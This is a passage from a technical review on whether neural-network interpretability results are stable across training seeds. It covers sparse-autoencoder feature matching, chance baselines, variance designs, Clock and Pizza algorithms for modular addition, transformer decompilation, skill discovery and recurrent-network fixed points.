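Rotating X leaves CKA unchanged. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) introduces a score that does depend on the axes, by checking whether random halves of a layer's coordinates arrange the inputs alike. One rotation cut that score from 0.903 to nearly zero, while CKA between the original and rotated versions stayed at 1. Two training seeds can therefore have high CKA but completely different features, and high CKA is even weaker evidence that they divide the task in the same way.

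### Matching by function

Two features can also point in the same direction but respond to different inputs. An SAE feature's direction determines what the feature adds to the activations, while a separate set of weights, the encoder, determines when it is active. For each pair of runs, Choi and colleagues therefore report both the cosine between matched directions and the correlation between the matched features' activity. Paulo and Belrose match features once by direction and once by encoder weights, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

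A more demanding test is to remove each feature and compare what happens. Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, did this for two image models. He matched features from different SAEs by direction, removed a feature and its match in separate runs of the model, and recorded the change in the model's output each time. If δ is the change from removing the first feature and δ′ the change from removing its match, the output error is

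ε = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

with the sums taken over a set of images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. A match whose removal changes the output in the right direction but only half as much just passes. Between 12 and 70 percent of pairs did so, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary.

Karl Li also calculated the same error at the layer where the features act, before the rest of the network has processed the change:

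layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activity across the inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If two features have the same activity on every input, ρ and r are both 1, but c must still reach 0.875 for the error to fall to 0.25. At c = 0.7, which many studies accept as a match, the error is 0.6, much too high for replacing one feature with the other.

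A perfect cosine doesn't establish agreement either. As a check, Li made copies of the SAEs that kept every direction but shuffled the encoder weights among the features. All 640 pairs had a cosine of exactly 1, but none passed the output test. The layer error correctly predicted the result of that test for nearly every pair. One persistent exception had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451, so later layers can magnify a small difference.

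Modules made of different kinds of parts can be compared by the effects of deleting them. One could delete the "inside" module from each of two odd-one-out networks and compare the accuracy lost on each subtask, even if one module was a set of weights and the other a block of directions. But this comparison is coarse, because deleting modules with quite different mechanisms can cause the same damage, and redundant weights allow different masks to pass the same deletion test. This may be why Lepori and colleagues found selective damage from "number" masks that shared as little as 13 percent of their weights.

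### What would unrelated decompositions score?

These scores mean little until we know what two unrelated decompositions would get. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks trained to solve physics equations, uses the one-to-one score between two dictionaries of random directions as its baseline. This baseline depends heavily on the number of dimensions. In the 768 dimensions of a GPT-2 small layer, a random direction's best match among 16,384 other random directions has a cosine of about 0.14. Eight times as many candidates would raise this only to about 0.16.

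Chance agreement is much higher in spaces with few dimensions. For two sets of 16 random directions in eight dimensions, one-to-one matching that ignores signs gives a score of around 0.6. Song and colleagues used dictionaries of this size in a synthetic test of whether SAEs recover known features. The standard SAE scored 0.63, hardly better than chance, while a variant called TopK scored 0.97.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that studies comparing two models often score every pair of layers and report the highest result. Even if all M pairs are unrelated, the expected maximum can exceed the average by an amount that grows with √(log M), so deeper models can look more alike just because they have more layers to search. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling how inputs are paired between the two models and repeating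 the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair. They count only similarity above what the shuffled versions typically reach. The same reasoning applies when researchers try several matching rules and report the one that gives the best agreement.

Random directions are also too easy a baseline, because real activations are not spread evenly around zero. Brzozowski and Chung grouped activations from a language model and an image model into clusters and compared the cluster centres. On average, the cosine similarity between two centres was 0.36 in the language model and 0.30 in the image model. Subtracting the mean activation reduced both figures to about zero. Features that stay close to the average activation will therefore look stable.

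Better baselines preserve more of the real setup. Karl Li trained SAEs on random data with the same covariances as the real activations, and only one of 5,120 matches into these SAEs passed his output test. When he kept the real SAEs but shuffled the matches, none of 4,608 passed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that few of their features recurred, although automatically written explanations of the features could still score well.

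The overlap expected by chance between two circuits depends on their size. Two random selections of 200 edges from GPT-2 small's 32,491 would share about one edge, a Jaccard overlap of 0.003, while two random selections of half the edges would have a Jaccard overlap of about a third. Circuits for unrelated behaviours may also share edges that matter for nearly every behaviour, so another behaviour's circuit would be a fairer baseline than a random one.

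Two runs can also agree because they were never independent. Brzozowski and Chung examined a type of SAE that its developers had presented as more stable, and found that every run started from the same dictionary, so the distance between runs was zero before training began. They recommend plotting agreement throughout training, since independent runs should start far apart and converge.

### Thresholds and the number of runs

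Many studies count two features as shared if their cosine similarity is above a cut-off, usually 0.7. Paulo and Belrose had some justification for this cut-off, because the matched features in their data fell into a high-similarity group and a low-similarity group. But 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the rotated pair above would barely count as shared. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, raising the threshold lowered the share of stable features for every type of SAE tested but didn't change how the types ranked. Comparisons within a study are therefore more reliable than the percentages themselves.

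If "stable" means "found every time", whether a feature counts as stable also depends on the number of runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a feature stable if it has a match in every other run, unstable if it has a match in none, and leaves the rest unlabelled. Its main experiments compare each run with two others. A feature with a 70 percent chance of reappearing in any one run would then count as stable 49 percent of the time and unstable 9 percent. With four other runs, it would count as stable only 24 percent of the time. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared one run with 95 others, enough to estimate each feature's probability of reappearing instead of assigning a label from two or three trials.

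Dead features, which are never active, are another source of discrepancy. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* filters out features that appear to have collapsed during training. Brzozowski and Chung note that two studies report conflicting results on whether TopK SAEs are more stable than standard SAEs, and that different numbers of dead features may partly explain the conflict.

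### Several networks, several analyses of each

For a numerical result, a nested design can estimate the training variance, σ²_T, and the analysis variance, σ²_A, separately. A researcher trains I networks and analyses each one J times. The average variance among analyses of the same network estimates σ²_A. The variance among the I network averages overestimates σ²_T because each average still contains some analysis noise, so the researcher subtracts σ²_A/J from it to estimate σ²_T.

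Skipping the subtraction makes noise look like real differences. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) divides the variance of benchmark scores among SAE types, training seeds and points in training without this correction. It warns that with four types and three seeds, this method would attribute some of the variance to SAE type even if the scores were purely random.

Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, worked out how many runs of each kind to do. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training examples from a finished network, so it too is a procedure applied after training, with its own seed. The variance of the overall average is

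(σ²_T + σ²_A / J) / I

With one network, I is 1, and repeating the analysis cannot bring the variance below σ²_T. Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 image classifiers for each dataset and ran each unlearning method ten times on every classifier. Most methods varied more between trained networks than between repeated runs on one network. Some methods were deterministic, so repeating them on one network gave the same result each time and did not measure variation between networks.

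Because training usually costs more than analysis, several analyses per network can still be worthwhile. If S is the share of the total variance that comes from training, the best number for a fixed budget is

J = √( (1 − S)/S × cost of training / cost of one analysis )

rounded up. If training costs 100 times as much as an analysis and each source contributes half the variance, J is 10. If training contributes 90 percent, J is 4.

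A researcher can separate the sources of variation further by testing every network on the same cases. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents that navigate grid worlds, tests agents from 30 training seeds on a shared set of maps. It distinguishes maps that are hard for every agent from maps that are hard only for agents from certain seeds, and separates both effects from the noise of repeated trials. Researchers studying circuits could use shared sets of prompts in the same way.

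In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied SHAP, a method that scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. They varied the training seed with the explanation procedure fixed, then varied the procedure's sampling with the network fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than resampling on small datasets, and less on large ones. The choice of measure also mattered, because the numerical distance between two explanations could be small even when the inputs ranked as most important had changed.

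A whole decomposition rarely reduces to one number, but the nested design also works with agreement scores. Suppose two analyses of the same network agree at 0.60 on average, and analyses of two different networks agree at 0.55. Repeated analyses of the same network already fall 0.40 short of perfect agreement, and retraining lowers agreement by only another 0.05. A study with one analysis per network would report only the 0.55 and might conclude that retraining changes the decomposition a great deal. If the two scores were 0.95 and 0.55 instead, retraining would account for most of the disagreement.

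The baseline can change this reading. If unrelated decompositions score 0.05, retraining reduces agreement above chance from 0.55 to 0.50. If they score 0.50, retraining halves it, from 0.10 to 0.05. A small gap also doesn't prove that the networks are alike, since a method whose repeated runs on one network agree at only 0.60 could miss real differences. The scores are not independent, because with five runs, each run appears in four of the ten pairs. An error estimate should therefore resample whole networks, not pairs.

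### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what the analyst wants to claim:

| Claim | What to repeat | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| This network has these particular features | The analysis | One-to-one cosine, together with correlation of activity |
| It handles a subtask in this region of its activations | The analysis | Subspace overlap, compared with r/d |
| These neurons form a module | The analysis | Adjusted Rand index, with Jaccard overlap for the module itself |
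| These edges produce the behaviour | The circuit search, with new samples and settings | Jaccard overlap, compared with other circuits of the same size |
| Deleting this part will damage "inside" and spare "in contact" | The analysis | Difference between the effects of removal |
| Networks of this kind divide the task this way | Both training and analysis | Correlation of activity, or damage to each subtask |

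Correlation between detectors' activity is a suitable measure for strong universality. For weak universality, it is better to compare how much removing each detector damages each subtask, since removing detectors that work differently can still cause the same damage.

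## Do small networks learn the same algorithm on every run?

A high agreement score between two decompositions doesn't show that either is correct. In very small networks trained on simple mathematical tasks, researchers can sometimes work out the whole algorithm from the weights and compare the algorithms that different networks learned. They still disagree about whether the networks are alike, mostly because they describe the algorithms at different levels of detail.

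### The Clock

The standard task is modular addition: adding two numbers, a and b, and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock p is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses p = 59. Its networks receive a and b as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate that 8 comes after 7, and score each of the 59 possible answers. The highest-scoring answer is the network's output.

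Neel Nanda and colleagues had already reverse-engineered one solution, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It has three steps.

1. The network places each number on a circle, so that a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1 the numbers lie in their usual order, and with k = 17 each number is 17/59 of a turn further round than the one before.
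2. It adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

   cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

   sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

Adding p to the sum only adds whole turns around the circle, so the network needs no separate step to take the remainder. But on a single circle, the two numbers next to the correct answer score 0.994, against 1 for the correct answer, so a little noise could change the result. Networks therefore use several frequencies and add up the scores. With frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the correct answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer scores only 1.94. Each frequency amounts to a subtask, and the network combines the results.

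### The Pizza

Step 2 of the Clock multiplies a number that depends on a by a number that depends on b, which a transformer's attention mechanism can do. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks whose attention was fixed to weight both inputs equally. These networks still solved the task, but with a different algorithm, the Pizza.

The Pizza starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two points:

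midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) )

The first factor sets the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is a direction that depends only on the sum. When the first factor is negative, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock. Since 10 and 6 also add up to 4 on a clock, their midpoint lies on the same line through the centre, but towards 8 o'clock. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one such line, so the network only has to find which pair of opposite pizza slices contains the midpoint.

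To do that it must ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on and double the angle. Absolute values achieve both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every t. They are also easy for a network to compute, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU is the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting score is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

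This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. The factor weakens the algorithm because when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the centre and every answer scores zero. On a clock face, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

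### Which one did a network learn?

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. The first, distance irrelevance, is based on the score the network gives the correct answer for each pair of inputs. It is the typical spread of that score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its spread among all pairs. A low value means the score depends mainly on the difference, as in the Pizza algorithm. The value was 0.17 for the example network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

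The second measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in the two inputs' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them). The Pizza algorithm first averages the embeddings, so the same small change to either should have the same effect. The similarity was 99 percent in the fixed-attention network and 33 percent in the other. The Pizza formula also explained about 99 percent of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores when only one circle was left in its embedding, while the Clock formula explained 75 percent.

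They then trained many transformers with attention between these extremes. These networks used αM + (1 − α)J, where M is the ordinary attention matrix, J is a matrix of ones, and α was drawn at random between 0 and 1. At low α the networks learned the Pizza, and at high α the Clock, with a fairly sharp change between them. The change came at a higher α in wider networks. Some networks near the boundary may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others, and many contain several imperfect Pizzas at different frequencies.

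Two networks can learn different algorithms from the same data because they differ in a design setting, α. Zhong and colleagues say that the initial weights matter too. But each run in their experiments had its own value of α as well as its own starting weights, so the results are better evidence for the effect of α than of the training seed.

The comparison also leaves out most of the networks. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 percent of the deeper ones, had embeddings close enough to circles to be included. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks' algorithms for later work. The cut-off was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have had slightly imperfect circles. How stable the circle appears across runs therefore depends on where the cut-off is set. *Beyond Neural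 Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes the two-dimensional circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, citing Zhong and colleagues' study as one of them.

### One family of circuits for many groups

Chughtai and colleagues extended the question to other mathematical groups. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and has to output the single rearrangement that matches doing one after the other. Modular addition is the special case in which the operations are rotations of a clock face.

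The proposed algorithm uses representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each operation so that the product of two matrices is the matrix for the combined operation, or ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c. The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, is largest when c is the correct answer, because c⁻¹ then undoes the combined effect of a and b. For rotations, the trace is 2 cos w(a + b − c), twice the Clock's score.

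Each group has a fixed list of basic representations, and a network can use any sufficient selection of them. For five objects, the simplest useful one is the "sign" representation, which is +1 for a rearrangement made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. It can't solve the task alone because 60 rearrangements share each sign. The "standard" representation gives every rearrangement a different four-by-four matrix.

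The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used the sign and standard representations, and its neurons divided cleanly between them. Of its 128 hidden neurons, 7 handled the sign representation, 119 handled the standard one, and 2 were never active. Removing the standard part of the computation from the neurons raised the error from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the sign part raised it only to 0.0009.

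Chughtai and colleagues then checked two architectures on seven groups, with four training seeds each, and found that the algorithm fitted all the networks. They also trained 50 networks on the rearrangements of five objects, changing only the seed. Most learned two representations, typically sign and standard, but some learned more. Three other representations appeared less often, and one six-dimensional representation never appeared. The networks consistently learned the sign representation early, but the order of the others varied, and simpler ones did not always come first.

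This is their evidence for weak universality and against the strong form. It depends on the shared algorithm being the right description, which later researchers disputed. Stander and colleagues reverse-engineered networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions in 2024. They concluded that the networks work with cosets, which are equal-sized classes into which a group divides, instead of multiplying matrices. (Whether several algorithms can correctly describe one fixed network is a separate problem.)

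### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, and that this algorithm is also built on cosets.

The Chinese Remainder Theorem makes it possible to split some modular additions into smaller ones. To find 8 + 11 modulo 15, for example, one can work modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately:

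- Modulo 3, both numbers leave remainder 2, so the sum leaves remainder 1. The answer is 1, 4, 7, 10 or 13.
- Modulo 5, the numbers leave remainders 3 and 1, so the sum leaves remainder 4. The answer is 4, 9 or 14.

Only 4 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, and finding each one is a subtask.

This can't work exactly for 59, which is prime, but a network can do something similar with waves. Suppose the correct answer is 0. On the circle with frequency 17, the nearest neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52, followed by 14 and 45. A neuron of that frequency that responds most strongly when the answer is 0 also responds quite strongly when it is one of these four numbers. On the circle with frequency 3, the nearest neighbours are 20 and 39, followed by 19 and 40. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of likely candidates, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset, and only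 0 is in both groups.

They support this account in three ways:

- They replaced the first-layer neurons' inputs with fitted waves, each the sum of one wave in a and one in b with the same frequency. In a wide range of networks this did not reduce accuracy.
- They proved that a number of random frequencies proportional to the logarithm of p is enough to separate the correct answer from the others. The number of frequencies that networks learned did grow roughly logarithmically, whether they had fixed attention, ordinary attention or no attention.
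- When p was 66, which has factors, all the designs favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets.

The account doesn't specify which frequencies a network will learn, and McCracken and colleagues accept that very different circuits may compute the features. They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph, which a programmer can implement with different data structures. What a network learns also depends on its depth and input format. Later layers of transformers contain waves in a + b that the team's networks without attention don't need. A one-layer network that receives its inputs as raw symbols tends to learn all the available frequencies (29 when p is 59). Similar networks with learned embeddings use only a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

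### Does the Clock exist?

In a follow-up by much the same team, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the pure Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Their argument starts from the waves in the first layer. If a neuron's waves in a and b have the same phase φ, meaning that they peak at the same number, its input is

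cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

The right-hand side depends on a and b only through the two sums in brackets, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. All such neurons at one frequency together carry only those two numbers, however many neurons there are, and their inputs form a disc. If the two phases vary independently, the neurons carry four numbers and their inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Neither case produces the Clock's circle in the first layer.

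Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the disc in networks with either fixed or ordinary attention. These included a Pizza and a Clock downloaded from Zhong and colleagues' collection, in which two dimensions explained over 99 percent of the variation among neurons of one frequency. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, learned the torus. The team also trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. With either kind of attention, the two inputs in that pair were usually close together on the circle, as expected if the phases are equal.

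The two kinds of network had overlapping results on gradient symmetricity, and these were closer to each other than those of any other two designs. But the difference was still large by the team's own scale. Some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also responded directly to a + b, so attention did a small part of the multiplication that the Clock requires.

The researchers disagree partly because they examined different parts of the network. Zhong and colleagues relied mostly on the output scores and how those scores change with the inputs, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined what enters the first layer of neurons. Networks can be similar in one of these places and differ in the other. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make a strong case that few networks, if any, are pure Clocks, but the output differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remain.

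### Turning networks into short programs

Several teams took years to analyse modular addition by hand. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of analysis for small transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. RASP is a family of programming languages whose instructions correspond to operations a transformer can perform, such as collecting information from selected positions in a sequence.

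Huang and colleagues' method first rewrites the network as a program that behaves the same way, except that it approximates layer normalisation. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a sequence, a four-layer network became a program of 16,201,616 lines. The method then removes every line the program doesn't need and, where possible, replaces the remaining operations with simple standard ones. This reduced the program to three lines, which in effect count each symbol and choose the one with the highest count. They are equivalent to the lines recovered from a one-layer network trained on the same task. Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program's predictions match the network's on at least 90 percent of inputs.

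To measure the effect of the training seed, Huang and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight tasks, keeping the architecture and settings fixed within a task. They compared the networks' pruned graphs, which show which components remain after pruning and how they connect. For pairs of networks with the same pruned graph, they also correlated the numbers inside the programs' operations.

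| Task | Decompiled, out of 10 | Different pruned graphs | Different programs | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 7 | 1 | – |
| Majority of zeros or ones | 10 | 6 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Three majority tasks interleaved | 2 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Count from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Sort | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Copy, no repeated pairs of symbols | 7 | 7 | 4 | – |
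| Copy, no repeated symbols | 7 | 3 | 3 | 0.94 |
| Copy in reverse, no repeated symbols | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0.67 |

On the majority task, ten networks had six different graphs among them but only one program. The program doesn't record which layer or attention head carries out a step, so networks with different graphs can share a program. Half of the tasks had fewer programs than graphs.

Three of the four correlations are high, but the measure leaves out the cases where networks differed most. For copying without repeated pairs, all seven decompiled networks had different graphs, so no correlation could be computed, and they produced four different programs. The correlation of 0.67 for reverse copying shows that even networks with the same graph can differ considerably in their details.

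The method also drops the 24 of 80 networks it can't decompile, some of which behaved differently from the rest. Huang and colleagues trained the networks on sequences of up to 50 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 150. On the counting task, only one of the ten networks still worked reliably on the longest sequences, and only one could be decompiled. For that task, the seed largely determined whether the network learned a general method. The evidence that retraining gives similar programs therefore applies mainly to networks that learned something a short program could express.

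Some variation could also come from the decompilation. When Huang and colleagues repeated the pruning with different penalties on program length, 10 of 21 networks gave the same program every time. Most of the others gave graphs that contained, or were contained in, the one originally selected. The ten-seed comparison can't show how much of the difference between programs comes from decompilation.

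### The level of description

Suppose one network adds numbers using waves of frequencies 3, 17 and 44, and another uses 5, 12 and 20. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full set of inputs, so matching the first-layer neurons by their inputs would find no counterparts. Both networks could still be carrying out the same approximate Chinese Remainder algorithm, and both could be of the Pizza type.

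Frequencies probably vary because the task doesn't favour any one of them. If a + b = c modulo 59, then 7a + 7b = 7c as well, so multiplying every number by 7 only relabels the addition table. That relabelling turns a circle with frequency 17 into a circle with frequency 1. All single frequencies are equivalent in this way when p is prime, so the starting weights must determine which ones the network uses. The definition of stability already allows for renaming the parts of a network, and it would be reasonable to allow for renaming the inputs here too. This wouldn't remove every difference, because some sets of three frequencies can't be relabelled into others. The explanation also fits the other results. The representations of a group of rearrangements are not interchangeable, and neither are the frequencies when p is 66, and in both cases some appeared much more often than others.

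At the most detailed level, what a network learns can depend on tiny differences in its starting weights, even when the training method makes its modules easier to see. Brain-inspired modular training, which Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark introduced in 2023, gives each neuron a position in space and penalises long connections, so neurons that work together tend to end up close together. In a 2023 experiment with this method, a perturbation of one millionth at initialisation changed the final modules.

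A more abstract description is more likely to hold across runs, but it supports fewer predictions. In the approximate Chinese Remainder account, the difference between Clock and Pizza is a detail of implementation, but it matters when part of the network is missing. When only three circles were left in the embeddings of Zhong and colleagues' networks, the Clock network still answered every question correctly, while the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91 percent. To predict the effect of deleting a particular group of neurons, a researcher also has to know which frequencies that network uses, and these can change with the training seed.

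## Do agents and recurrent networks learn the same skills on every run?

The networks in the modular addition experiments receive two numbers and give their answer in a single step. An agent that builds a tool and a recurrent network that has to remember a signal both work over many time steps. A decomposition of such a task also has to include when each part is used, so two runs can learn the same parts but use them at different times.

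### Cutting behaviour into skills

Option discovery often starts from demonstrations, which are recordings of the states and actions of an agent or person doing the task. *DDCO* (Krishnan, Fox and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to robots, including one that picks up a surgical needle and inserts it into artificial tissue. The method treats each recording as the output of a two-level agent. A high-level policy η picks an option, and picks again whenever that option's stopping rule ends it.

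The recordings don't show which option was active, so the method alternates between two steps:

1. Using the current options, it estimates how likely each one is to have been active at each moment.
2. It adjusts each option to fit the moments where it was probably active, and adjusts η to match.

In two of the needle recordings, the method found the same options for grasping and lifting the needle. It found different options for the last stage, because the needle had to turn in different directions.

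Repeating the analysis could move the boundaries between skills, change what a skill does, or change how many there are. Krishnan and colleagues chose the number of skills that best predicted recordings they had held back, because adding skills can only improve the fit to the recordings used to learn them.

They also tested stability directly. They ran the method ten times on the same recordings from different starting values, labelled every time step with its most likely option, and compared the labels using normalised mutual information. One common version is

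NMI = 2 I(A, B) / (H(A) + H(B))

where I(A, B) is the mutual information between the labels from runs A and B, and H is the entropy of each run's labels, a measure of how varied they are. Identical segmentations score 1, whatever the options are called, and unrelated ones score about 0.

Normalized mutual information (NMI) is sensitive to where the boundaries between skills fall. Suppose run A assigns steps 1 to 20 to fetching a key and steps 21 to 35 to walking to the door, and run B puts the boundary after step 25. The two runs agree on 30 of the 35 steps, but their NMI is only 0.51. If run B instead keeps A's boundary and splits the first skill in half, the NMI is 0.78.

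Krishnan and colleagues describe three ways the method can fail. The high-level policy may choose every action without using the options, one option may be used in most states, or several options may learn the same subtask. Duplicate options can make two runs look more different than they are, because each run can divide the same steps differently among the duplicates.

The starting values matter because a random policy explains almost none of a robot's movements, so small differences determine which option gets which stretch of a recording. Small early leads have a similar effect in module collapse. Krishnan and colleagues grouped the recorded states into clusters and trained a starting policy on each, and they made the high-level policy choose options at random until the options had formed. With these two changes, agreement between runs rose significantly. The variation in how well the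 options fitted the recordings fell by more than half in a simulated pushing task, and by less on data from real robots. Some of the extra agreement may come from the more similar starting points, as it did for the SAEs that Brzozowski and Chung examined.

### Different skills from the same demonstrations

Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) report a clearer case of instability in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, from research they did between 2018 and 2021. Their agents move around a four-by-four grid, collect wood and stone, turn them into a handle and a head, and combine the two into a hammer. An agent can make either part first.

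Vereecken and colleagues ran option discovery once to obtain four options, then trained many new agents that could use them. Of the 100 agents they examined, all of which had made the head first, nearly 60 began with the same option. Two other options then covered two equally short routes, and agents used the fourth mostly towards the end. Separately trained agents therefore used a fixed set of options in similar ways, although selecting agents that worked in the same order removed some of the variation.

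When Vereecken and colleagues reran the discovery step with new seeds, "quite different option behaviors emerged". Most agents made the hammer in a different but equally efficient order, and they used the options at different times. Because the order of work changed, the runs differed in more than how the options were labeled. Vereecken and colleagues explain that many sets of options fit the demonstrations equally well. They had limited what each option could represent so that it would carry over to new tasks, and this left the choice of options open. They give no agreement score, so the size of the difference is hard to compare with results from other methods.

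The demonstrations came from a planning procedure that computed the best action in each state without using options. Neither set of skills therefore describes how the demonstrator worked, even if it summarises the behaviour well. But the new agents do select from the options they received. The discovery seed is an analysis seed for the demonstrator, but it is one of the random choices made in building the new agents.

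In *Diversity Is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) train an agent without demonstrations by rewarding it for skills that a second network can tell apart. Their training curves are similar across seeds, but this doesn't show that the skills are the same. An agent could learn to hop and roll in one run and to crawl and spin in another, and score equally well in both.

### Skills named in advance

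When designers fix the skills beforehand, every run has the same skills and only their use can vary. Jetti, Khayyat and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots*, gave a four-legged robot two skills, walking to a place and pushing an object. They fine-tuned a small language model on about 8,000 simulated examples to plan which skill to use, on which object, and with what target position.

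The planner was trained three times with different seeds and tested on a type of task missing from its training. In this task, the robot has to push one object out of the way, walk to a second, and push that one to a goal. A smaller transformer was also trained from scratch for comparison. The table gives the number of successes in 30 scenes.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, correct order of skills | 24 | 16 | 20 |
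| Language model, plan works | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| Small transformer, correct order of skills | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Small transformer, plan works | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Jetti and colleagues say the correct order appears consistently in every run, but the totals range widely, from 16 to 24. The totals also don't show whether the runs succeeded on the same scenes. Runs 1 and 2 could have as few as 10 successful scenes in common, or as many as 16. Run 1 may also have an advantage, because they chose one of the fine-tuning settings by its results on similar scenes.

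The small transformer's runs agreed almost perfectly on the order of skills, but nearly all its plans failed. After moving the first object, it typically sent the robot towards the final goal instead of the object it had to push next. A decomposition that recorded only the order of skills would look very stable but would not show why the plans failed.

### Fixed points in recurrent networks

A recurrent network has no explicit list of skills, so researchers look for parts in the way its activity changes over time. The network keeps a state h, a list of numbers that it updates at every step from the previous state and the current input x:

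h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t)

A fixed point is a state h* that the update leaves unchanged, so that h* = F(h*, x). To see what happens around it, researchers approximate the update near that point:

h_t − h* ≈ J (h_{t−1} − h*)

The eigenvalues of the matrix J determine whether a small push to the state shrinks or grows. If all of them are smaller than 1 in magnitude, the state returns to the fixed point, which can therefore store a memory. At a saddle, pushes in some directions die out and pushes in others grow. A network can also have a line of fixed points, called a line attractor. The state stays wherever the last input left it along the line, so its position can hold a running total.

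In a standard test task, a network receives occasional values of +1 or −1 on three inputs and must output the latest value from each. Networks usually store the eight possible combinations as stable fixed points at the corners of a cube, with saddles between the corners that direct the state from one memory to another.

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 96 network designs on this task with 30 seeds each, for a total of 2,880 networks. They did the same for two other tasks, generating a sine wave and adding up whichever of two noisy signals a cue selects. They then compared the networks in two ways.

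One comparison used linear maps to align the activity of two networks. By this measure, networks grouped strongly by architecture and activation function. In one example from the cued task, trained and untrained networks with the same activation function were more alike than trained networks with different ones.

In the other comparison for the memory task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues turned each network's fixed points into a graph. They started the network close to each fixed point 100 times and recorded which fixed point it reached. The graphs were very similar across all designs. The cued task also had a common solution, with a line attractor for each signal, but its details varied more. The arrangement of fixed points depended on the activation function, and the more complex architectures spread the running total over many directions, while the simplest used one.

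This is good evidence that fixed points are a more stable description than the overall shape of the activity. It is weaker evidence about stability across training seeds, because most of the comparisons are between network designs. The graph comparison also requires networks to have the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the less than 10 percent of networks that had an unusual number. Those networks are the most likely to have solved the task differently.

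### Motifs shared between tasks

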